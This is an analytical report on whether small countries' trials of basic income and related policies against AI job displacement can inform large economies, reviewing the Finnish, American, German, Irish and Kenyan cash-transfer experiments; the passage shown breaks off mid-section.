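# Can Small-State Policy Experiments on AI Displacement Spread to Large Economies?

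## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence does a growing share of work that employers used to pay people for. AI displacement is the resulting loss of jobs, hours or pay. If it became large, many households would need income other than wages. Economists and politicians have proposed several ways to provide it, including a regular cash payment to everyone, a tax on AI companies and public ownership of shares in them. No large country has yet adopted any of these in response to AI. A common suggestion is that small countries should try such policies first while larger ones watch. People make a similar suggestion about safety regimes, the rules and bodies that make AI developers and users test their systems, disclose risks, report incidents and answer for harm.

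One argument for testing policies in small countries is that they can act quickly. Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2017), in *Small State Foreign Policy*, credit small administrations with an informality and flexibility that large ones lack. They are writing about diplomacy, but the point plausibly extends to tax law and benefits, because fewer ministries and layers of government have to agree. Some small countries also keep excellent records. Denmark and Finland can link a person's job, pay and benefits through a single identity number, so researchers can follow everyone a change affects without relying on surveys that many people don't answer. Danish data have already produced one of the clearer measurements of AI's effects on work, which were less than 1 per cent, according to a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), *AI and jobs*.

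A bad policy in a small country also does the world little harm. Denmark, for example, has six million people, less than a thousandth of the world's population. Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, made this argument about American states in 1932, when he dissented from a ruling that struck down an Oklahoma law requiring a licence to sell ice. He wrote that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" and try out new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". A sovereign country can experiment with more than Oklahoma could, because it sets its own taxes, benefits and immigration rules.

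When a policy experiment fails in a small state, its residents bear the full consequences. Small states are also not necessarily well administered. Thorhallsson and Steinsson cite an account of newly independent Tuvalu in which only two Tuvaluans working in the country had university degrees. Small countries also depend on open trade far more than large ones do, which limits what they can tax without driving business away.

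### Two senses of "spread"

Asking whether an experiment can spread means asking both whether its finding holds elsewhere and whether other governments will adopt the policy. For example, if a cash payment left Finns working about as much as before, the first question is whether it would do the same for Germans. One kind of spread often happens without the other. A government can copy a neighbour's scheme because it looks modern, or because a trading partner insists on it, without reading the evaluation. Political scientists count learning from results as one of four mechanisms by which policies spread, alongside competition, imitation and coercion. A finding can also hold everywhere without the policy being adopted, because no finance minister will fund it.

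A small-state experiment can help a large economy only if three things happen. The trial must measure something that matters precisely enough to tell success from failure, the result must hold in a larger economy, and a larger government must act on it. The chances of these steps multiply, so if each had even odds and they were independent, all three would happen one time in eight.

### The terms

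A small state is a sovereign country of fewer than about 10 million people, such as Finland, which has about 5.6 million. Thorhallsson and Steinsson find that most academic definitions set the limit at 10 or 15 million, and a few go up to 30 million. More than half of the members of the United Nations have fewer than 10 million people, so many countries could run such experiments. Sweden, with 10.5 million, falls just outside the definition, but this makes little difference here. The looser term "small jurisdiction" also includes self-governing parts of countries, such as Alaska.

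A basic income is a regular cash payment to individuals with no means test and no work requirement. Alaska's yearly dividend, for example, goes to rich and poor residents alike. The Basic Income Earth Network, the main international association on the subject, uses a stricter definition that requires the payment to go "to all". Very few experiments meet that standard, because nearly all pay a chosen group. It is more useful to call both kinds of payment a basic income and to keep the word "universal" for schemes that pay everyone, as the Marshall Islands scheme does for its resident citizens.

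A trial, or pilot, is a time-limited test of a policy on part of a population, for example two years of monthly payments to a few hundred families in one city. In a randomised trial, the people who get the policy are chosen at random. Finland ran one from January 2017, paying a monthly sum to 2,000 unemployed people drawn at random. Random selection makes the result believable because volunteers might have been more energetic, or more desperate, than other unemployed people, and nobody could have separated the effect of the money from the effect of those traits.

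External validity is whether a result found in one place, group and time holds in another. In research on AI at work, for example, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the productivity gains from AI tools at 20 to 60 per cent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 per cent in field experiments. AI helped in both settings, but a budget based on the controlled trials would have overestimated the gains in the field.

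General equilibrium effects are changes in prices, wages, profits and taxes that appear only when a policy reaches a large share of an economy. Giving 2,000 tenants scattered across a country a few hundred euros a month won't change rents, but if every tenant receives the money, rents may rise and landlords may end up with part of it. Even a well-run small randomised trial can't detect this. Trying the policy across a whole small country can, at least in principle, though prices may move less in a country that imports most of what it buys than they would in Germany or the United States.

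Kenya comes up often in this literature, although it has more than fifty million people and is not a small state. Its trials are relevant because they put large amounts of cash into small local economies, whole villages at a time, so researchers could measure the effects on prices, wages and businesses as well as on the people who received the money. The trials therefore come closer than most rich-country pilots to testing general equilibrium effects, even though a village in western Kenya is very different from an economy with widespread AI.

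### How much displacement there had been by late 2026

Most studies of generative AI and employment have found no clear decline in the occupations most exposed to it. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, asked how large a job loss those studies could have missed.

They begin with time use. Between late 2024 and mid-2026 employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their work hours using generative AI. They reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours by it, or roughly a third of an hour for each hour of use. Now suppose employers turned every saved hour into lower employment. Meng and Chen call this extreme full conversion and use it as a benchmark. Their model of the response in an occupation $o$ is

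$$\Delta \log L_o = -q\,D u_o,$$

where $L_o$ is employment, $Du_o$ is the share of the occupation's work time done with AI, and $q$ measures how strongly employment falls for each unit of that time. If AI takes up a tenth of the hours in an occupation and $q$ is 0.36, employment there drops by about 3.6 per cent.

Using the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, they re-estimated two earlier comparisons of more and less exposed occupations. In the comparison first made by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale, the data are compatible with a $q$ as high as 0.39, and full conversion of saved hours into lost employment requires only 0.36. In the other, which follows work by the economist Bharat Chandar, the figures are 0.45 and 0.35. Both comparisons are compatible with full conversion and also with no job losses. A separate regression on 686 occupations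 gave the same result, and its standard error would have to shrink by 51 to 64 per cent to rule out the benchmark.

The 0.39 is uncertain because the calculation assumes that AI hours rise in proportion to an occupation's measured exposure and that every occupation responds alike, and because Meng and Chen made several of their choices after they knew the results. If AI hours rose with exposure just over 10 per cent more steeply than they assume, the Budget Lab comparison would rule out full conversion after all. A rough estimate across 22 broad occupation groups has hours rising much less steeply, which would make full conversion harder to rule out. Still, AI use was low enough that even a serious effect would be hard to see. Full conversion would amount to about 2 per cent of American employment, or around three million jobs, and these studies could miss it.

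Employers' announcements suggest a larger effect. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. According to the news site ad-hocnews, the firm ties a quarter of dismissals to AI, a big jump from the year before. Since the firm counts announcements, this must be a share of announced cuts, not of all layoffs. The figure is also second-hand and comes without the period it covers, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude.

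Both findings can be true, mainly because the job losses are small relative to total employment. US employers announced about 1.2 million job cuts in 2025. A quarter of that would be 300,000 jobs a year, or about a fifth of one per cent of American employment. The statistical comparisons could miss a loss ten times as large. Many people who lose these jobs also find others, and total employment reflects only the net change.

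Employers' stated reasons for job cuts are also weak evidence. A company may credit AI for cuts caused by poor sales, or avoid mentioning AI because it sounds heartless. Amazon confirmed 16,000 corporate job cuts in January 2026, after 14,000 the previous October, and had earlier said the reductions were not about AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional just got more real*).

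Some displacement takes the form of jobs that nobody fills rather than dismissals. The evidence is strongest for young workers. Meng and Chen cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a 19 per cent employment gap for Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, and another, by Tucker, that found a 12.4 per cent decline among those aged 22 to 24. Neither finding is conclusive, because Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline to monetary policy, the gap in the first study partly predates generative AI, and young workers suffered similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. In Denmark, as mentioned, the effects were close to zero. Still, if AI has started to displace people on any scale, the first sign would probably look something like these results for young workers.

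*IAB-Studie* (2026), published by ntv in October, reported that Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) had found no significant job losses from AI in the country so far. Andrea Nahles, who heads the federal employment agency, expects AI to remove about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and create a similar number, Mureithi reports. The forecast loss is less than 2 per cent of the jobs in Germany.

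### What governments have said

Politicians are already considering responses to AI displacement without waiting for the statistics. In the last week of January 2026 Jason Stockwood, Britain's investment minister and a former technology investor, told the *Financial Times* that the government was weighing a universal basic income for workers in industries that AI threatens. Rogelberg, who reported the interview in *Fortune*, quotes him as wanting "some sort of UBI, some sort of lifelong learning mechanism as well". He had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it. These remarks are far from legislation, but they come from a minister in the government of a large economy.

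In October 2026 Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was still considering basic income as an answer to AI's upheaval of the labour market, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026), a report on the site FinanzNachrichten. A journalist then asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz about the idea at the government's digital summit. The Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026), dated 2 November, points out that Merz could simply have said no, which was his party's line. Instead, he said that he had always been reserved about the idea and saw many drawbacks, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that politicians would have to think about such things in the coming years. He declined to rule out a basic income, which is weaker than the sympathy the headline credits him with.

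The American argument is mostly about timing and cost. In a Semafor debate in April 2026, Alex Bores, a Democratic candidate for Congress, proposed an "AI Dividend", payments to Americans that would start automatically when certain economic triggers were met, funded by a tax on AI usage and government stakes in the leading AI companies. He called it an insurance policy to be bought before a few firms had captured the gains. Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute replied that unemployment stood at 4.3 per cent and that $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget. A government that suspected both men were right, about the danger and the cost respectively, would have good reason to want to see the policy work somewhere cheaper first.

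The Stanford Basic Income Lab counts 163 basic income programmes in the United States alone, 41 of them active, according to Rogelberg. But these mostly pay low-income people in a single town or county, using donations or one-off public money, without changing the economy around them. None has had to raise the tax that would pay for a national scheme, and none has tested whether employers and landlords would change their behaviour if everyone received the money.

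## The Finnish experiment and later trials in rich countries

Parliament passed a law for Finland's national trial, the state paid for it, and participants could not refuse. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2021) describes it as the first nationwide randomised experiment on basic income in an advanced economy. The trial is still the best evidence from any small state on how such a payment affects work, although it tested a much narrower policy than its planners had drawn up.

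### The design

Unemployed Finns who belong to an unemployment fund and have worked recently receive a benefit based on their previous pay. This benefit averaged €1,371 a month in 2017. Most others receive a flat-rate benefit of about €697 a month before tax from Kela, the state's social insurance institution. The trial covered only people aged 25 to 58 on the flat rate. In December 2016 Kela randomly chose 2,000 of them, and the remaining 173,000 or so served as the control group.

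Many of these people had poor prospects in the labour market. About a quarter came from abroad and a third had no schooling beyond the compulsory level, according to Salokangas, Sirniö and colleagues in *Lessons from the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*. Their average income was around €10,600 a year, compared with €35,000 for other Finns of the same age.

From January 2017, each of the 2,000 recipients received €560 a month, tax-free, for two years. This was roughly equal to the flat-rate benefit after tax, so recipients who stayed unemployed were no richer than before. But those who found work kept the whole €560 on top of their wages, while people in the control group lost benefit as their earnings rose. Recipients also no longer had to look for work, agree a plan with the employment office or join a training programme.

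Some parents still had to look for work. The ordinary benefit includes a supplement for children and the basic income did not, so Kela let parents claim the difference if they met the usual conditions.

Jauhiainen, Kangas and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of the experiment* that compulsory participation avoided the bias that volunteers would have introduced. Only 94 people left before the end, for reasons such as starting a pension or moving abroad. The state registers covered everyone in both groups. The employment offices received no list of who was getting the basic income, so they had no reason to treat recipients differently.

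### The participation tax rate

The trial's main purpose was to find out whether unemployed people would work more if work paid better. Economists measure this with the participation tax rate, the share of a wage that a person loses to taxes and reduced benefits on moving from unemployment into a job:

$$\text{PTR} = 1 - \frac{Y_{\text{work}} - Y_{\text{out}}}{W},$$

where $W$ is the gross wage and $Y_{\text{work}}$ and $Y_{\text{out}}$ are the household's disposable income with and without the job. At a rate of 100 per cent, taking the job leaves the household exactly where it was.

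Under the ordinary Finnish rules, an unemployed person who took a job at €2,000 a month, a typical full-time wage for a cleaner, paid income tax on it. Unemployment benefit fell by 50 cents for every euro earned above €300 a month, and housing benefit, which many claimants also received, fell by 34 cents. Verho and colleagues put the average participation tax rate, the share of earnings lost to taxes and reduced benefits, at 65.5 per cent, which left the household €690 a month better off. With the basic income, the rate was 42.5 per cent and the household was €1,150 better off. Recipients therefore stood to gain about €460 a month more than the control group from the same job.

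The improvement was close to nothing for a few hours of casual work, and at a part-time wage of €1,000 the rate fell only from 53 to 41 per cent. Workers gained the full €560 only at wages between about €1,700 and €2,500. People who received both housing benefit and social assistance, the last-resort payment for the poorest, still faced a rate of 61 per cent at €2,000, down from 81, because those benefits kept shrinking as their earnings rose.

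The offer was still very generous. Nobody's taxes rose to pay for it, and *The Finnish Basic Income experiment* (2021), a summary by the state economic research institute VATT, describes the incentives as larger than any realistic nationwide policy could provide.

### What happened to work

In the first year recipients worked 1.5 days more than the control group, which averaged 49 days. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.3 days fewer to 5.4 days more, so the true effect could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of about a tenth.

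That upper limit is informative because the incentive was so large. The share of a €2,000 wage that a household kept rose from 34.5 to 57.5 per cent, an increase of two-thirds. Employment can have risen by at most 11 per cent in response. Dividing the second increase by the first gives roughly 0.16, which VATT reports as the highest participation elasticity compatible with the results. At that elasticity, a 10 per cent increase in the share of the wage a household keeps would raise employment in this group by 1.6 per cent. The calculation assumes that releasing people from compulsory programmes did not itself reduce their employment. If it did, the effect of the incentive alone may have been larger than the total effect.

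Recipients made little use of that release. They spent almost 100 days on average in training and other labour-market programmes during 2017, although nothing obliged them to. Verho and colleagues think the main reason was money, since participants could collect a supplement of €4.74 a day and €9 towards expenses. The result is therefore weak evidence that claimants would stay engaged without sanctions, though it better supports the idea that small payments encourage attendance.

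Verho and colleagues suggest that the incentive, though large, had little effect because many recipients lacked the skills for the jobs where the reward was greatest. Tax credits for low-paid workers have raised employment more in Britain, the United States and Canada, often among people closer to the labour market. If the skills explanation is right, workers whose skills lose their value because of AI may respond much as these Finns did, since a bigger reward for taking a job is of little use to someone no employer wants to hire.

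In the second year recipients worked 6.6 days more than the control group, with an interval from 1.3 to 11.9. This time the difference is statistically distinguishable from zero, but on 1 January 2018 the government had introduced the activation model, a reform that cut the benefits of unemployed people who had not been sufficiently active in the previous three months. The reform applied to the whole control group but only to those recipients who claimed the top-up for children.

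The reform could have narrowed the gap by pushing people in the control group into jobs, in which case the basic income's own effect was larger than 6.6 days. It could also have widened the gap by pushing them into courses that took up time they would otherwise have spent working. Nobody can separate these two effects with these data, and Verho and colleagues call the interpretation unclear. Accounts that give a single figure of about six days usually rely on the Kela-led evaluation, which counted days of work from November 2017 to October 2018, and ten of those twelve months fall after the reform.

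Salokangas and colleagues pooled the two years and measured employment at the end of each. It was 2.8 percentage points higher among recipients, against a starting level of 12.8 per cent. Men accounted for most of the rise, and recipients under 40 gained twice as much as older ones. These figures also include 2018, so the same doubt applies to them.

### Health, voting and what faded

The weakest part of the evidence is a survey, widely covered in the press, in which recipients reported better well-being than the control group. Only 31 per cent of the recipients and 20 per cent of the controls whom interviewers tried to reach took part. People with a foreign mother tongue made up a quarter of the target group but only about a tenth of the respondents. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this, but Jauhiainen and colleagues still avoid causal claims. Recipients also knew they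 were in a famous experiment, and some may have wanted it to succeed.

The registers provide better evidence, because they record what people did, including those who did not respond to the telephone survey. During the trial, the share of recipients buying psychiatric medicines was 1.6 percentage points lower than in the control group, from a base of 20 per cent. The share with a psychiatric contact in primary care was 1.5 points lower, from a base of 6.6 per cent. In a separate analysis, which Salokangas and colleagues cite, Hämäläinen, Simanainen and Verho estimated that purchases fell by 8 to 11 per cent.

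Improved mental health is a likelier reason for the fall in psychiatric medicine purchases than people losing touch with their doctors. Purchases of other kinds of drugs did not fall, Finland subsidises psychiatric medicines generously, and the drop was greatest among people who had not used them before. Recipients' money worries had also eased somewhat, since their disposable income was on average about €1,550 higher and fewer of them needed social assistance.

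Another study of the registers found that recipients were more likely to vote. Two analyses disagree about births. One found fewer births among women who received the payment, while Salokangas and colleagues, using a different sample and method, found no effect. With so many outcomes to test, some will show a difference by chance, so the disagreement is a reason not to read too much into any single result.

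Most of the gains disappeared after the payments ended. In 2019 and 2020, employment, use of social assistance and psychiatric contacts were back at the control group's levels. The estimate for medicines was still 1.3 points lower, but it was too imprecise to count as a lasting effect. Former recipients had about €350 less disposable income than the control group. Participants had known from the start that the payments would end in December 2018, so they had little reason to reorganise their lives around them.

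### Why the plan shrank

The researchers had wanted a bigger experiment. In August 2016, when critics from every party were attacking the bill, Olli Kangas, then Kela's research director, explained what had gone wrong in a Kela blog post titled *The Finnish basic income experiment*. The preliminary plan started with all adults below retirement age. It included payments of €550, €650 and €750, new tax schedules to match, and possibly 10,000 participants. It also proposed a second sample concentrated in certain municipalities, to show how a basic income affects people who don't receive it.

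The government's €20 million budget ruled out much of this. Paying the 2,000 participants €560 a month for two years came to almost €27 million, but most of that replaced benefits Kela would have paid anyway. A freelance or self-employed participant would have cost about €14,000, so the whole budget would have covered about 1,400 of them before administrative costs.

Taxes were the next obstacle, because a real basic income would need higher taxes on earnings to recover part of the payment from people in work. The tax authority said it could not change its rates in time for a January 2017 start, and for political reasons the government did not want to delay. The trial therefore ran under the existing tax rules. This made the payment look better to recipients than any affordable national scheme would, and left the costs of such a scheme out of the experiment.

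Finland's constitution requires the state to treat people equally unless it has a good justification. Producing useful knowledge can count as a justification, but for a first attempt the ministry settled on a single payment level, equal to the existing benefit, so researchers could not tell how behaviour varied with the amount. Kela's computer staff were also busy with another reform due on the same day, the transfer of social assistance from the municipalities.

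Kangas's defence of the result was sensible. Researchers can detect only a large effect with a small sample, so he wanted an offer generous enough to produce one. "If this generous model has no effect, what will?" he asked. He hoped a larger, cost-neutral trial would follow.

### Finland's benefits after the trial

In 2018 the Finnish government turned down Kela's request for money to extend the basic income trial to people in work, and the payments stopped on schedule. A later government repealed the activation model from January 2020, but that only restored the earlier conditions for unemployment benefits.

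Finnish policy has since moved away from the trial's design. In April 2024 Petteri Orpo's centre-right government abolished the child supplement and the €300 a month that unemployed people could earn before their benefit shrank. Benefits now fall from the first euro of wages, which makes small jobs less worthwhile. In 2026 Finland merged its two flat-rate benefits into a single means-tested general support payment that requires recipients to seek work.

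These choices followed from the governments' budgets and views about welfare more than from the trial. The trial succeeded in producing evidence, but its employment results did little to support the policy it tested and gave the governments no strong reason to choose differently. An expensive increase in the financial reward for work had barely changed how much people worked, and a finance ministry could fairly conclude that such increases were a poor use of money.

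### Extra money in Illinois and Texas

The Finnish payment did not make unemployed people richer. The best place to see what happens when a regular payment does add to people's income is a trial in Illinois and Texas run by OpenResearch, a nonprofit laboratory. According to *Supplemental Analysis Plan for Post-Transfer Outcomes*, by Bartik, Broockman and colleagues, the organisers gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years and gave a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month.

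Participants had an average household income of $29,000 a year, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%. The two sets of payments cost almost $40 million, and $24 million of that came from OpenAI through OpenResearch, according to the University of Toronto, where one of the lead researchers teaches. OpenAI has an interest in what the public thinks should happen to displaced workers. Random assignment and a public register of the planned analyses protect well against that interest influencing the findings.

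In the first published estimates, from 2024, recipients worked slightly less than the control group, by about 1.3 hours a week, and the share working or looking for work was two percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Recipients' income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, so roughly an eighth of the $12,000 replaced earnings they would otherwise have had. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure.

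Press reports described this both as proof that cash does not discourage work and as proof that it does. The Week's *Big Tech's answer for AI-driven job loss* includes both descriptions and adds that recipients were 10 per cent more likely to be actively looking for a job. They were also choosier, and The Decoder reports that they prioritised interesting or meaningful work. These findings are compatible, because someone with extra money can search for longer and turn down a bad offer. However, the researchers found no sign that recipients ended up in better jobs.

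Recipients spent about $310 a month more than the control group, mainly on rent, food and transport, and gave more help to others. Futurism also reports 20 per cent less problem drinking and 53 per cent less use of painkillers not prescribed to them. Recipients saw doctors and dentists more often, but their physical health hardly changed. In 2025 OpenResearch reported that parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely.

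Mental health improved at first, and then the improvement shrank while the payments were still arriving. The Decoder attributes this to the pandemic, rising food prices and the end of emergency aid. But the control group lived through the same events, so those events alone cannot explain why the difference between the groups narrowed. Recipients may have got used to the money, which would be a bigger problem for proposals to make payments permanent.

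The latest research examines what remained after the payments ended. On 24 July 2026 the AEA RCT Registry, where American economists record their trials, published an update marking the fieldwork complete and adding the team's plan for analysing outcomes after the payments. In September the UBI piloters network (2026), an association of people who run basic income pilots, announced a randomised evaluation of a guaranteed income programme's effects 18 months after it ended. The network notes that recipients' finances have consistently improved during payment, but that it is largely unknown whether the gains last.

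### Germany and Ireland

Germany's trial comes closest to testing a comfortable basic income in a large European economy. Mein Grundeinkommen, an association that campaigns for basic income, used private donations to pay 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. Researchers at DIW, an economic research institute in Berlin, compared them with 1,580 people who received no payments. Everyone was between 21 and 40, lived alone and had a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month, and most had jobs.

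Both groups worked about 40 hours a week. Recipients changed jobs and took up further education more often, were more satisfied with their lives, and saved a good part of the money. The result is encouraging, but with 122 recipients the comparison could easily miss a drop of an hour or so a week, like the one in Illinois and Texas. It also provides little evidence about parents or people over 40. The participants were volunteers, from a pool of more than two million applicants, and knew that campaigners were hoping for good results.

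Ireland, with about 5.5 million people, limited its trial to artists and other creative workers. From 2022 the government paid 2,000 of them €325 a week, or about €1,400 a month. It chose them by lottery from about 8,000 eligible applicants and followed 1,000 of the unsuccessful ones as a control group. The government wanted to give artists more time for their art, so it judged the payment by different standards from Finland's.

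Recipients' monthly income from their art rose by more than €500 compared with the control group. Their income from other work fell by about €280, and they drew about €100 less in social benefits. A 2025 cost-benefit analysis for the government put the return at €1.39 for every euro of net cost. Most of that return was a monetary value that the analysts assigned to improvements in psychological well-being, not money anyone received, so the ratio depends heavily on how they calculated that value.

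The Irish government extended the pilot to February 2026 and replaced it with a permanent scheme, which also pays 2,000 artists €325 a week. An artist can receive it for three years out of every six. Unlike the Finnish experiment, the Irish pilot led to a lasting policy, though a modest one. The scheme's budget is capped, it supports a group that is popular with voters, and it is not meant to replace the benefit system. In 2026 Scotland announced a £30 million basic income pilot for up to 2,000 artists, according to Santens (2026) in *ITSA Newsletter*, an American campaigner's monthly bulletin. If all 2,000 places were filled, the budget would come to £15,000 per artist, about a year's payments at the Irish rate.

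### The AI Dividend

All these trials began before AI displacement was a serious concern for governments, and none selected people because a machine had taken over their work. The first trial to do so is the AI Dividend, which two American nonprofits, the AI Commons Project and What We Will, launched in March 2026. Recipients get up to $1,000 a month along with mentoring, training and project work. Business Insider's *A tech worker coalition is piloting a basic income program* (2026) reported in May that nearly 50 people were taking part. Some had lost technology jobs, and others could not find a first one.

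The programme started with only $300,000, enough to pay 25 people for a year or 50 for six months, according to Gizmodo's *A Program Is Now Sending Basic Income Payments to AI-Impacted Workers*. The organisers hoped to distribute $3 million with help from the big AI companies.

The trial does not appear to have a comparison group. Moneywise's *A basic income program trial is sending $1,000 each month to people* reports that the organisers are collecting data on how the money helps recipients, but no published account mentions anyone they track but do not pay. They also do not choose recipients by lot. Staff assess applicants on a rolling basis, according to a passage from the journalist Brian Merchant's newsletter that the forum user porcoesphino quotes. Without a comparison group, even if most recipients find jobs within a year, the organisers will not be able to tell how many would have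 found them without the payments.

The organisers missed an opportunity to make a comparison. They were already working with about 270 people whom the software company Oracle had laid off. Had they chosen recipients from that list at random, the others would have made a natural control group, and only a few surveys would have been needed. The comparison still could not have shown whether the cash or the training helped, because recipients would have got both and the control group neither.

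The programme also does not meet the strict definition of a basic income used by the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN). Nicholas Salazar, one of the organisers, agrees that it is targeted, conditional and limited to between six and twelve months. It resembles private unemployment insurance with retraining, and could become a useful test of such insurance if it grew and added a control group.

### What the trials together say about work and well-being

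Advocates can point out that none of the randomised trials above led large numbers of people to stop working. Employment in Finland held steady or rose, Germans kept their hours, and Americans worked slightly less. Irish artists moved from other jobs into the work they had trained for. Recipients were better able to pay for food and rent, and some measure of mental health improved in nearly every trial, at least for a while. The Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026), which draws on more than 250 American pilots from the past decade, presents cash as a way to help families through life's transitions, which would include losing a job to AI.

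Sceptics think basic income costs a lot for small and temporary gains. In the Semafor debate, Ryan Bourne said that recipients in the American trials worked less and had more leisure, with little sign of more entrepreneurship or lasting gains in mental health. That is a fair account of the OpenResearch results. Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Business Insider that he would rather expand unemployment insurance and direct money to those who need it most. Altman, who put $14 million of his own money into such research, no longer thinks a basic income is a good plan, according to the same article.

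The two sides disagree more about which findings matter than about the findings themselves. A payment can change how much people work in two ways. It makes them richer, so they can afford to work less, and it may change how much they keep from an extra hour's pay. The American trial mainly tested the effect of being richer and found a small reduction in work. The Finnish experiment mainly tested the reward for working and found a small increase or none. A national basic income would combine both effects with the higher taxes needed to fund it, which would reduce the reward for working. No trial in a rich country has yet tested all three together.

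The trials were short, which makes their results harder to apply to a permanent scheme. Few people would give up a good job for a payment that stops in two or three years, so the trials may understate how many would leave work if the payment were permanent. They may also understate the benefits, since a long degree or a new business takes longer than that to produce returns. More pilots do not solve this if they are also time-limited. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), of the American Enterprise Institute, counted 35 randomised trials among the recent American pilots, 30 of which report employment results, but these are time-limited too.

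The evidence on work also has different implications if displacement becomes severe. When employers are short of staff, a payment that leads people to work an hour less each week reduces output and tax revenue. When there are more applicants than jobs, someone else may take that hour, so the loss is much smaller. Finland's economy was growing during its trial, and the American payments overlapped with one of the tightest labour markets in decades, so neither trial could show how people behave when jobs are scarce.

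## The Kenyan experiments and their effects on the local economy

The rich-country trials had two large limitations. None of the payments lasted more than about three years, and the recipients were too few and too scattered for their spending to change the economy around them. Researchers have addressed both in rural western Kenya with GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people's mobile phones. In one experiment, they compared a basic income promised for twelve years with one that stopped after two and with a single lump sum. In the other, they gave one-off grants of about $1,000 and varied the share of villages that received them, to find out what happened to people who got nothing.

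Paul Niehaus, an economist on both teams, co-founded GiveDirectly and has chaired its board. Michael Faye, who worked on the basic income experiment, is one of its directors. Both men have an interest in favorable results, but both teams chose the villages by lottery and registered their main outcomes in advance, which leaves less room for that interest to affect the findings.

### Twelve years, two years or all at once

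*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in 295 villages in Bomet and Siaya, two of Kenya's poorer counties. In the year before it began, 85 per cent of households had gone hungry at least once. A control group of 100 villages received no payments. In 44 villages every adult receives $0.75 a day, paid monthly for twelve years from 2018, which is enough for basic food and perhaps a little schooling or health care. In another 80 villages adults received the same daily amount for two years. In the remaining 71 each adult received about $500 at the start, roughly the value of the two-year payments. Every adult in the 195 paid villages was eligible, about 23,000 people in all, and the money went to individuals, so a woman who left her partner kept hers.

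The team surveyed the villages between October 2019 and January 2020. By then the three groups had received almost the same amount per person, so any differences between them came from when they received the money and what they expected to receive later.

| Change compared with control villages | Monthly for 12 years | Monthly for 2 years | Lump sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of businesses, including farms | +14% | +5%* | +20% |
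| Business revenue | +41% | +15%* | +72% |
| Revenue minus costs | +52% | +27% | +65% |
| Hours worked per household | +2%* | +4%* | +3%* |
| Household consumption | +5%* | +8% | +7% |
| Household savings | +29% | +34% | +32% |
| Share of people with signs of depression | −8 points | −7 points | −4 points |

*Too imprecise to distinguish from no change, even at the lenient 10 per cent level.*

Most of the business growth was in small shops. People did not work less overall. In the twelve-year villages, the average household did about 100 fewer hours of paid work for others a year, a drop of a tenth, but made up for it with more hours in its own business or on its own land.

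Short trials may understate how many people would give up work if a payment were permanent. A twelve-year promise is much closer to permanent than the payments tested in Finland or Texas, and the researchers found no sign that it reduced total work. They can rule out a fall of more than about 3 per cent in a household's hours. But many Kenyan villagers, unlike most employees in rich countries, have a farm or a stall to turn to when they leave a job. Employers near the villages could also hire workers from elsewhere, and wages rose. If a whole country introduced the payment, employers could replace those who left only by hiring immigrants or the unemployed.

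The same money did less for business when it came as two years of monthly payments than as a lump sum, which Banerjee and colleagues attribute to startup costs. In their simulation, a shop needs $2,900 of stock and fittings before it earns anything, with dollars adjusted for Kenyan prices. A household with a lump sum of $3,000 opens the shop immediately, and one with twelve years of payments ahead saves up and opens it later. A household with two years of payments doesn't open it, because by the time it has saved enough, the income it would use to build up the business is about to stop. When the researchers halve the cost of the shop, all three households open it immediately.

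Their survey data on savings clubs fit this account. Members pay in regularly and take turns to collect the whole pot, which turns small payments into a large sum. Households in the twelve-year villages paid in 70 per cent more than control households, compared with 8 per cent more in the two-year villages. The evidence that a longer promise produces more business is only suggestive, because the difference in net revenue between the twelve-year and two-year villages, 52 per cent against 27, could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence of a difference between the lump sum and the two-year payments, at least for the number of businesses and their revenue.

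The lump sum did the most for business but less for people's mental health than the monthly payments. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this was because lump-sum recipients had invested the money and had nothing to fall back on if the investments failed. A government replacing lost wages would have to choose between the two effects or offer people some of each.

The business gains were also fragile. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020), by the same team, found that recipients were modestly less hungry, ill and depressed than the control group during Covid-19, but had lost the extra income from the non-farm businesses they had started. The twelve-year payments continue until about 2030, so later surveys can show whether those businesses recovered and whether the lump-sum villages kept their early lead.

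### Measuring the effect on people who got nothing

Banerjee and colleagues could say little about prices, because the treated villages were spread too thinly around the markets. The grant experiment was better suited to that question. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied 653 villages in Siaya, home to about 280,000 people. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, in three payments over eight months, to households living under thatched roofs, a simple sign of poverty. About a third of households qualified, and more than 10,500 received grants. The grant equalled three-quarters of such a household's annual spending. In the twelve months when transfers peaked, they equalled about 16 per cent of the treated villages' annual output.

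In an ordinary trial, researchers compare villages that got money with villages that did not. That comparison is misleading if recipients spend some of the money in the control villages. For example, when a recipient buys roofing sheets from a seller in a control village, the seller earns more. Both villages are now better off, so the gap between them is smaller than the true effect of the cash.

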